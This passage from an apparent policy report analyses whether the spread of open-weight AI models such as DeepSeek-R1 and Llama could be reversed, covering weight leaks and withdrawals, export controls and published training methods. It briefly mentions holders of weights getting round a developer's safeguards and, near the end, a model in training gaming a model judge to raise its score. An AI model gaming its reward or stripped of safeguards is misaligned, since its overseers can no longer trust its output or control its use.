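Encryption shows what happens when those conditions are not met. Anyone could copy the code, officials could not see who had it, and online commerce had no good substitute for it. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking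 and shopping.

Training the largest models looks more like building battleships, because it depends on a few suppliers and large facilities. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes around 90 percent of those chips. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with 100,000 H100-class chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

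Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Their evidence is that rivals catch up within months, but those rivals were free to train. Scher and colleagues disagree with them less than it seems, since they accept that an American pause on its own might gain only about six months and propose stopping the followers as well. At the end of 2025, chips were still a bottleneck for the biggest training runs. They are a much weaker bottleneck for running a finished model, and they would become weaker for training too if algorithms kept improving.

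AI research is harder to control than battleships but easier to control than encryption code that fits on a T-shirt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that attendance at the main conferences is about 70,000, while millions of people know the basics. They concede that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Published model weights, however, are as easy to copy as the encryption code was.

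A technology is also easier to give up when it has a substitute, though people have sometimes given one up without a substitute. People who decided against cloning a child could still have one in the ordinary way, but the ban on strep A trials left people without a vaccine. In 2025 most offices could still replace AI with the staff who had done the work before. For a government that fears a rival's superintelligence, the only substitute is proof that the rival has stopped, so much of the draft treaty deals with inspection.

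### Where the two views part

Precedent thus suggests that reversal is more likely where the activity is large, visible and controlled by a few people or organisations, but it provides little evidence for reversal elsewhere. The disagreement about what was permanent at the end of 2025 can be reduced to seven points.

| Point in dispute | Effectively irreversible if | Only costly to undo if |
|---|---|---|
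| Recall of copies | too many unknown people hold the weights | the holders who matter are few enough to reach |
| Useful life of copies | old models stay useful and anyone can run them unseen | they become obsolete, or others can restrict their use |
| Suppression of methods | competent strangers can rebuild the models from published work | the work still needs scarce chips or know-how, as nuclear weapons need scarce materials |
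| Pull of sunk capital | the money already spent leaves owners unable to stop | owners can write the money off and close or reuse the buildings |
| Withdrawal from use | whoever stops loses to those who continue, and nobody can arrange a joint exit | people can still do the work without AI, or can stop together |
| Recovery of skills | the last people able to teach a skill leave before anyone relearns it | practice and training bring the skill back |
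| Cleaning of the written record | nobody can reliably separate machine-made text from human writing | older archives, labels or detection tools allow a good enough separation |

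## Whether released weights can be withdrawn

Developers and websites have withdrawn published AI models several times, and each case provides some evidence on the first point in dispute, whether copies can be recalled. That evidence depends on how long the file was available before it was withdrawn and whether other people could still get it afterwards.

### A leak and two quick deletions

Meta had an unusually good chance of containing LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, because it never meant to give the public the weights. On 24 February 2023 it offered them to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta approved applicants case by case, so it knew who was supposed to have the file. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that about a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop found that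 anyone could easily download it through various torrents. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add a torrent link there.

According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be asking websites to remove the model. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice that named a single repository (a public project folder). GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all users' copies of it on the site, 403 in all. GitHub could remove them after one complaint because it controlled the pages, but no company controlled the torrents. In June, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), the two US senators still described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world.

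The leak shows that a list of authorised holders is of little use once one of them passes the file on. It doesn't show how far a determined recall could have gone, because Meta probably had little reason to keep chasing the original after it published the weights of LLaMA's successors itself.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster, but copies still spread. One of its research teams announced the model on 15 April 2024, posted the weights of two versions, and deleted them a few hours later. The team's Hugging Face account, WizardLM, apologised for missing a required test for toxic output and promised to restore the model once it finished the test. By then several people had downloaded and re-uploaded the weights, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet.

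Some of these people were hobbyists, but a company that runs models for paying customers also kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. One re-uploaded copy, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still online in July 2026 and showed 9,808 downloads for the previous month. Microsoft had released the two versions under a permissive licence, so its legal case against the copiers would have been weaker than Meta's.

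Microsoft went through something similar the next year with a speech generator that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code from GitHub on 5 September, after finding that people were using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). But Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of a smaller version. In August 2026, Bezzam was still offering a larger version, which is missing from Microsoft's list, as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

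### Withdrawing models that people already relied on

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for about two years when the New York company Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. One reason for removing it was that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to child sexual abuse imagery in LAION, an index of online pictures that developers used to train this and other image models. Another was that the researchers had identified the old, lightly filtered Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images.

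ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION took down its index immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the models already trained on the original version. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked Runway why its model was still publicly accessible, and Runway took it down days later. The company called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

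Other users had replacements online within nine days. One replacement, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers an exact copy of Runway's file, as shown by its matching hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Another copy, from an account called SD v1.5 community, showed 2.36 million downloads on 4 November 2025. Hugging Face's standard count covers only the last 30 days, according to a reply in the site's forum thread *Model download statistics*, so the figure leaves out most of the fourteen months since Runway removed the original.

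*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on Hugging Face using the site's internal download records. Among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came first, with 2.8 percent of downloads. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that had been withdrawn, came second and fifth, with 2.4 and 1.1 percent, so together they were downloaded more often than DeepSeek-R1.

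Much of that traffic may come from software rather than people. Many programs looked up settings on Runway's page, and some stopped working when it disappeared. The day after the removal, a developer, dn6, told users that anyone who had already saved the files could still run their programs, and that everyone else could point theirs to another copy. Longpre and colleagues try to exclude automatic traffic by counting downloads only in a model's first year online, because old models attract many requests from outdated software. But a fresh upload of an old model counts as new, so its automatic downloads can still be included. The figures show that the model was easy to get and that many programs still fetched it, but not that millions of people wanted it.

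Civitai, a website for sharing image models, attempted a much larger removal in 2025. Under pressure from payment companies, it announced in May that it would ban models designed to depict real people. Users had made sexual images without consent with many of these models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 elsewhere. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before the deletions, and users who had already started an archive worked faster after learning of the ban.

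Civitai's removal is the most encouraging case for withdrawing a model, because roughly nine in ten of the deleted models were not among the archived ones that 404 Media counted. Most of these were probably obscure, so fewer people would have had a reason to save them. However, the people who made or downloaded these other 45,000 models may well have kept them, and the archivists were still adding to their collection when 404 Media wrote about it. The removal made the models harder to get, which may have spared some victims, but Civitai could not make anyone delete a private copy.

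These withdrawals are weaker evidence about recall than they first appear, because the companies removed their own pages or complained to other websites, and nobody seriously tried to make private holders delete their files. The record is also biased towards failure, since a withdrawn model is more likely to be reported if it reappears. The cases do show that deleting a model at the source doesn't work once people who want it have had even a few hours to copy it. Whether a government could do better depends on how many people have copies and how determined they are to keep them.

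### How far DeepSeek-R1 and Llama had spread

By the end of 2025, the most popular open-weight models had been downloaded far more times than WizardLM-2 could have been in its few hours online. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. It counts 323.7 million downloads of Meta's Llama models by the end of August 2025 and 476 million by March 2026. DeepSeek's models had reached 128.2 million by the end of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, the most of any model with more than 250 billion weights.

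These figures count requests for files, not people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, which by default means a small file containing the model's settings. A request for information about the file counts too, even if the file itself isn't downloaded. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the site doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user. A company that tests its software a hundred times a day, and checks for the model each time, can add a hundred downloads a day without obtaining a new copy.

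R1's size is another reason for caution. It has 671 billion weights, while Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million. Few people own hardware that can run a model more than 1,600 times that size at a useful speed. Storing a copy is much easier, since several hundred gigabytes fit on an ordinary large disk, but it seems unlikely that anywhere near 25 million people kept one.

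The count also misses copies. Lambert and Brand point out that people get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and that a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to many customers. The figures also exclude torrents and disks passed from hand to hand. Repeated requests therefore make the download count too high as a measure of how many people hold a model, while private copying makes it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

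Longpre and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts each user at most once a day for each model, and still find 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Someone who downloads the same model once a week for a year is counted 52 times, so even this measure can't show how many users have a copy.

A developer would have some information about who holds its weights. Hugging Face sells large publishers a log of every request for their models, with the country and a code for the user's account or internet address. The publisher can use the codes to estimate how many different users downloaded a model, but it can't turn them back into names. Meta also requires people who want Llama models from its own page to accept conditions or share information about themselves. That gives Meta at best a partial list, because people can also get the models from others.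 One of the ten most downloaded new models in the ranking by Longpre and colleagues was a compressed version of a small Llama model that someone else had repackaged.

Such repackaging is now a large part of how models spread. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model. According to Lambert and Brand, Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. Even then, developers were building new models on weights that Meta had published long before.

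DeepSeek made R1 harder to recall by distilling it into smaller models. One of these, based on an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost as many as R1. It contains none of R1's weights, so even a recall that removed every copy of R1 would not affect it.

### The chance that no copy survives

In the earlier example, 1,000 holders each have an independent 99 percent chance of deleting the file. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent, and on average ten copies would survive. For even odds of removing every copy, each holder would need a 99.93 percent chance of deleting the file. For a 95 percent chance of removing them all, each would need a 99.995 percent chance.

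These calculations assume that each holder decides independently, but copies on the same website are kept or removed together, as when GitHub applied Meta's notice to all 403 repositories. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this changes the answer for the same 1,000 copies.

| Who holds the copies | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate people, each with a 99 percent chance of deleting | 0.004 percent |
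| One website holds 990 and has a 99 percent chance of deleting them all at once; ten people hold the rest, each with a 99 percent chance of deleting | 90 percent |
| The same website holds 990; each of the other ten people has only a 50 percent chance of deleting | 0.1 percent |

In the second row, the website's operator makes one decision for 990 copies, so a recall has to persuade only eleven parties, and its chance of success is 0.99¹¹, or about 90 percent. The third row shows that this advantage disappears if the ten people are stubborn. The number of copies therefore matters less than the number of people who would independently decide to keep one. A government should expect to do well with websites and large companies but badly with private collectors, who are enough to make the recall fail.

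Even a very cautious estimate suggests that removing every copy of R1 would be hopeless. If only one in 10,000 of its 24.8 million downloads reflects a separate person who kept the file, there are about 2,500 holders. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of deleting it, the chance of removing every copy would be less than one in 60 billion. That figure is far too precise because it assumes independence, but a more realistic calculation would also have to include holders who never meant to comply.

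The calculation also treats the number of copies as fixed, but an attempted recall can increase it. Civitai's users copied faster once they learned of the ban, and people replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 within days of its removal. A government that announced a recall of R1 six months in advance would give people six months to make copies. If it acted without warning, it would still have to find everyone who already had a copy before any of them uploaded it again.

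### Models that did disappear

Some models become unavailable, usually because too few people cared about them. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of the model pages it examined (0.2 percent) were no longer accessible. An inaccessible page is only weak evidence that a model has vanished, because the owner may have moved it or made it private, and people who downloaded it earlier may still have copies.

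Complaints from people who want a file and can't find it are better evidence. *From Release to Adoption* (2025), a study of the difficulties software developers have when reusing existing models, lists 37 cases in which developers were missing files they needed to run a model or resume its training. Some were no doubt broken links that somebody later repaired. Even so, the cases fit GitHub's point that most of what people post online stays obscure. If only a small research group has copies of a model, one failed disk can be enough to lose it permanently.

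Models disappear far more often when users never had the weights. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat an experiment on models that an online provider had been running for its customers. The researchers took their measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had stopped serving ten of the fifteen models they had named, which it could do without anyone's cooperation. The study had also tried models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which publish weights. When a provider stops serving such a model, people lose only one way of using it.

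When the WizardLM-2 team discovered its mistake, it had posted two versions of the model and had announced, but not posted, a third with 70 billion weights. Microsoft could still withhold the third, but not the two it had already posted.

### What would show that a recall had worked

Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, so a claim that a model has been withdrawn would have to rest on failed searches. The easiest search, for files on public websites whose hash matches the original, would miss derivative models and even a copy with a single changed weight. Investigators would also need to compare the weights themselves or test how suspicious models answer, and watch for new derivatives that could only have come from the withdrawn model.

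A stronger test would be for investigators to pose as buyers, offer a good price, and promise sellers that they would not be prosecuted. If nobody produced a working copy over several years, even though people still wanted one, the recall would have succeeded for most practical purposes. Failure to find a copy would be much weaker evidence if the model had become so outdated that nobody wanted it.

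A partial recall could still be worthwhile. Removing a model from the main websites keeps it from people who won't search for long and stops some software from downloading it automatically. That might reasonably be enough for a government concerned about casual misuse, but not for one that fears a few capable and determined attackers.

On 31 December 2025, anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 or a popular Llama model from the developer's own page. Closing those pages would have been easy, but it was effectively impossible for any government or plausible coalition to recover the copies people had already downloaded.

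## Whether an old copy stays useful and its use can be restricted

A government that cannot recall DeepSeek-R1 may not need to if newer models make it as obsolete as a 1990s word processor, or if governments can stop people from using it. By Verbruggen's functional standard, the surviving copies would then hardly matter. Whether R1 becomes obsolete depends on what people want it for, and governments' ability to restrict its use depends on who runs it and where.

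### How models go out of date

Most people want the best model they can afford to run, so they abandon an open-weight model when a better one appears. This is how Llama lost its lead among new derivatives. By mid-2026, according to a July analysis in the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for about 40 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. The developers of SEA-LION, Singapore's flagship national model, had also switched to Qwen. This shift didn't require the consent of the people who held the old weights, whereas a recall fails if a holder refuses to comply.

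However, people who drop an old open model often take up a newer open one, which nobody can recall either. A particular file matters less as it ages, but people other than developers still hold capable models. Old models also lose importance only if new ones keep being released. If governments stopped the publication of new open models, existing copies would become more valuable to anyone who could not use a closed service or did not want a company watching, because those copies would remain the best available to them.

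### How far open models trail closed ones

A centre at NIST, the US government's standards agency, tests AI models and estimates how far open models are behind the best models. According to the National Law Review, the centre put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Both figures are near the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, although the two organisations measured different things.

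The gap in a particular skill can be smaller than the overall figure. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China denied that Chinese models are still six months behind in cyber attack. They cited an American AI developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is not very different from six, and the finding came from one of Zhipu's competitors, but NIST also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open one yet at cyber tasks.

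These measurements cover only the newest open models, so they show little about the copies people already held at the end of 2025. If the best open model was eight months behind in May 2026, it roughly matched the best closed models of September 2025. R1 was sixteen months old in May 2026 and had not improved. It falls further behind the best models every month, regardless of how closely newer open models follow them.

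A short lag makes R1 obsolete sooner, because a better free replacement arrives sooner, but it also means the public permanently acquires each new ability sooner. With a lag of eight months, the abilities that only closed models had on 31 December 2025 would be publicly available by about the end of August 2026. On the cutoff date, however, governments and developers could still have prevented those releases, though they were unlikely to.

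### The hardware an old model needs

A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Engineers can choose how precisely to store each weight. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values and a 4-bit number has only 16, so the smaller format usually makes the answers somewhat worse. Eight bits make a byte, so a billion weights take up one gigabyte at 8 bits and half a gigabyte at 4 bits.

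| Model | Weights | Memory at 8 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 671 GB | about 336 GB |
| Distilled version, larger | 32 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Distilled version, small | 7 billion | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |

The model also needs some working memory for the text it is processing, which the table leaves out.

An Nvidia H100, the chip that the MIRI draft treaty uses as its unit, has 80 gigabytes of memory. R1's weights therefore need nine of these chips at 8 bits and five at 4 bits. At the draft's price of $500,000 for sixteen, nine cost about $280,000 and five about $156,000. The larger distilled version fits at 4 bits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes, and the small one runs on an ordinary laptop. People working at home usually have to settle for models like these, which are weaker than R1.

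That is a barrier for a hobbyist but not for a foreign government or a profitable criminal gang, either of which could also rent the chips. Patient users could run a large model more cheaply on a workstation with enough ordinary memory, because many large models, including R1, use only a small part of their weights at each step. Beam, an American open model, activates only 23 billion of its 501 billion weights at a time (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). At 4 bits per weight, such a model has to read 11.5 gigabytes for each word fragment it writes. A workstation that reads 100 gigabytes a second could therefore write at most about nine fragments a second, which is slow but usable.

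R1 will also become easier to run at home, even as it falls further behind newer models. It will always have 671 billion weights, while the computers people buy for other reasons will probably have more memory each decade.

### Abilities that do not expire

Owners of old weights can train them further, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into other companies' models. Someone with a 2025 model could do the same in 2028 using answers from a 2028 model, so the age of the weights does not determine what they can do. But a small model can absorb only so much, and the training costs money. A developer willing to pay will normally start from the newest base available, as Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, did when it built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Further training therefore matters most for people who cannot get a newer model.

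Old weights can also stay in use inside products. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into software without disclosing where the model came from. A customer may therefore use a 2025 model for years without knowing it. The committees estimate that replacing such models can take months of work.

As Özcan and colleagues note, people who hold a model's weights can also get round the safeguards its developer built in.

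How much an old model matters depends on its use. If a 2025 model can write a fraudulent letter that deceives a pensioner, better models in 2028 will not make that letter less convincing, though pensioners may become more suspicious. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still in use three years after its release, partly because it was good enough for what its users wanted. By contrast, an attacker who uses a 2025 model to find software flaws will have a harder time each year against a bank that updates its systems, though not against a clinic that never does.

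An attack in late September and early October 2026 suggests that criminals do not always need the best model. Someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committees, citing public reports, write that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. By then, NIST's centre had rated a Zhipu model as probably the most capable open model. The attack is evidence about the copies held in 2025 only if the DeepSeek model was one of them, and we cannot tell from one case how often attackers choose older models.

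The argument that old copies become less useful with age is therefore fairly strong for commercial use, where customers compare a model with its rivals, but weak for harms that need only a fixed level of ability. For the worst of these harms, such as help with a biological weapon, the risk from old copies depends on whether any model published by the end of 2025 had already reached that level. If none had, old copies would become dangerous in this respect only if someone improved them.

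### Whom a restriction can reach

The US government can quickly cut off a closed model, as it showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. According to the National Law Review, Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards. A similar licence requirement for R1 would do very little, because DeepSeek cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

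Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of published models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. R1's size creates one because few customers want to buy the five or more H100s needed to run it, and many instead pay a hosting company to run large models for them. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A rule for those providers would apply to Airbnb's use of these models without anyone having to search Airbnb's computers.

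The Trump administration has considered such a rule. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, summarising Axios's reporting, describes a possible executive order that would impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies that host Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned against going too far. If the large cloud companies stopped offering Chinese models, he wrote, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". The government would then know less about who was using the models.

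The US government already knows rather little about the use of open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He adds that OpenRouter's records do not include models that companies run on their own machines. Even the government's own use was hard to track. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations.

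### Purchasing rules and derivative models

Governments have most control over what they buy and use themselves. By February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, American states were restricting it. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one governor's order that barred employees from using DeepSeek on state devices and anyone from downloading it over state wireless networks. The order did not stop people from downloading it at home on their own devices.

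The federal government went further on 24 July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Many contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they supplied or used such products, and report any they find within three business days. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader.

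Some of the reasons DHS gave apply poorly to a downloaded copy. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists data storage on servers in China, the personal details DeepSeek collects when users open accounts, and flaws in its iPhone app. A contractor that runs R1 on its own server in Virginia avoids all three. But DHS also objected to the free models themselves, and its order covers them. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the department must review the order every year, so a later secretary could drop it.

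A Senate proposal to restrict ten Chinese developers' models at the Department of Defense shows how hard it is to define a derivative. According to Zhou, Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would cover any model whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted one, through further training, distillation, compression or merging. One of R1's distilled versions would be easy to classify, since Alibaba made the weights, DeepSeek produced the training answers, and both companies are on the list. It would be harder to classify an American company's model trained on a million examples, 20,000 of them from R1, because 2 percent may or may not count as "substantially". An inspector with only the finished weights probably couldn't find those 20,000 examples, so the rule would depend on suppliers keeping honest records.

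A purchasing rule can work without reaching everyone. A contractor that lies may lose its contracts, and an agency that replaces DeepSeek with another model has reversed its own dependence even if others keep using it. The House committees compare Chinese AI with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American telephone companies installed despite a warning from Congress in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Replacement was slow and expensive, but the government could find the owners and pay them to change. AI models are harder to find than telephone equipment, though easier to replace once found.

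### Sanctions and export controls

Officials have also discussed adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. A listing does not by itself stop Americans from downloading models that the developer gives away. Zhipu was already on the list when it released what NIST called the most capable open model at cyber tasks. Financial sanctions could do more to discourage American companies from paying a developer for a licence or support, but a private user who already has the model file makes no payment that a bank could block.

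Export controls on the weights themselves have a similar gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule exempted models whose weights were public. It therefore would not have covered R1 or the Llama models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

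Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check each recipient's identity, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. That is a serious drawback for future releases, but identity checks would not affect anyone who already has a copy. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focus more on the companies that provide access to models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks. The EU's AI Act is more lenient and exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026).

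The remaining way to restrict use is to limit the supply of chips. The November 2026 rule that ended the Biden controls also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Chip controls could hinder the training of new models and so reduce the number of future releases, but they would do little about models already released, since five H100s are enough to hold R1.

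### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had restricted government use of DeepSeek but had not banned Chinese open-weight models outside government. Zhou found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. On 1 October two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. In November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

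The House committees recommended wider limits on 20 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want Chinese models kept out of all federal systems, contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Even these proposals would leave most private companies free to use the models.

Congress was closer to acting on chips. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The politics could also change soon, because the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

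Companies may stop using Chinese models even without a ban. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models, so Cursor has an alternative that many companies lack. If Cursor does phase out the Chinese models, its experience will be useful evidence of how much time and money such a change takes.

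### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be how much people still use models from 2025 in, say, 2030. Hosting companies could publish the share of their requests that goes to models of each age, and a survey could ask companies what they run privately. Police and security firms could record which model an attacker used whenever they can establish it. If 2025 models had almost disappeared from all three sources, ageing would have made the old copies unimportant for most purposes. Low use would be less reassuring if attackers had moved to newer open models, since they could return to the old ones if new releases stopped.

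Researchers could also test the copies directly by taking R1's original weights in 2030, training them further with the methods and budget that a small criminal group might have, and comparing the result with what the same group could get from other sources. R1's survival would matter little unless the improved model still gave dangerous help that people could not get elsewhere.

At the end of 2025, American agencies and large companies could still have stopped using R1, though they would have had to replace it and check their suppliers. No government or plausible coalition could have stopped private users everywhere from running the small distilled versions on their own computers, so that use was effectively irreversible for as long as anyone found them worth running.

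## Whether published methods can be suppressed or forgotten

If every copy of DeepSeek-R1 were deleted, a competent group with enough chips could still build a similar model, because DeepSeek had published a long account of how it trained R1 and the underlying ideas had been in print for years. To undo the arrival of such models, governments would therefore have to get rid of the method as well as the files. They could try to suppress the method, or stop people from practising it and wait for the skill to die out.

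### Four ideas in print

Researchers at Google published the first of these ideas, the transformer, in 2017. A transformer splits text into word fragments called tokens. For each token, it calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Older language models had to finish processing one word before starting the next. A transformer in training processes all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

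Scaling laws let developers predict how well a larger model will perform before they pay for it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as its developer adds weights, text and computing. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that to make the best use of a computing budget, they should increase model size and text together.

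This work also popularised the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3, the model that was turned into R1. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each one. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for R1. Anyone who has read the papers can do this calculation and know roughly how much computing to buy.

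Training on human feedback turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions helpfully. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the first model produces answers, the second scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. By 2025 developers could use a model in place of some of the people. For one part of R1's training, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge the pairs, and they kept 66,000 pairs.

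The newest idea is to apply reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a simple program can check. Guo and colleagues did this first with an experimental model, R1-Zero. Without showing it how to reason, they gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with ready-made tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the program rewarded correct answers, with a further reward for following the required format.

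The training procedure then compares each attempt's reward with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. Training makes whatever led to the right answers more likely and whatever led to the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method needs questions that the model gets right some but not all of the time.

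R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this with 32 questions a round, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It also began writing longer solutions and going back over its own steps.

Guo and colleagues describe the method's limits. No simple program can judge an essay, and when another model does the judging, the model in training tends to find ways to raise its score without writing better. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. To produce R1, DeepSeek added rounds of training on selected examples and used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024 and now covers R1, sets out the same stages in order, so readers no longer need DeepSeek's own paper to learn them.

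### Four months of secrecy

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning but did not give the details. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable abilities, and explained how it had trained it. OpenAI's secrecy therefore kept a working method from the public for about four months.

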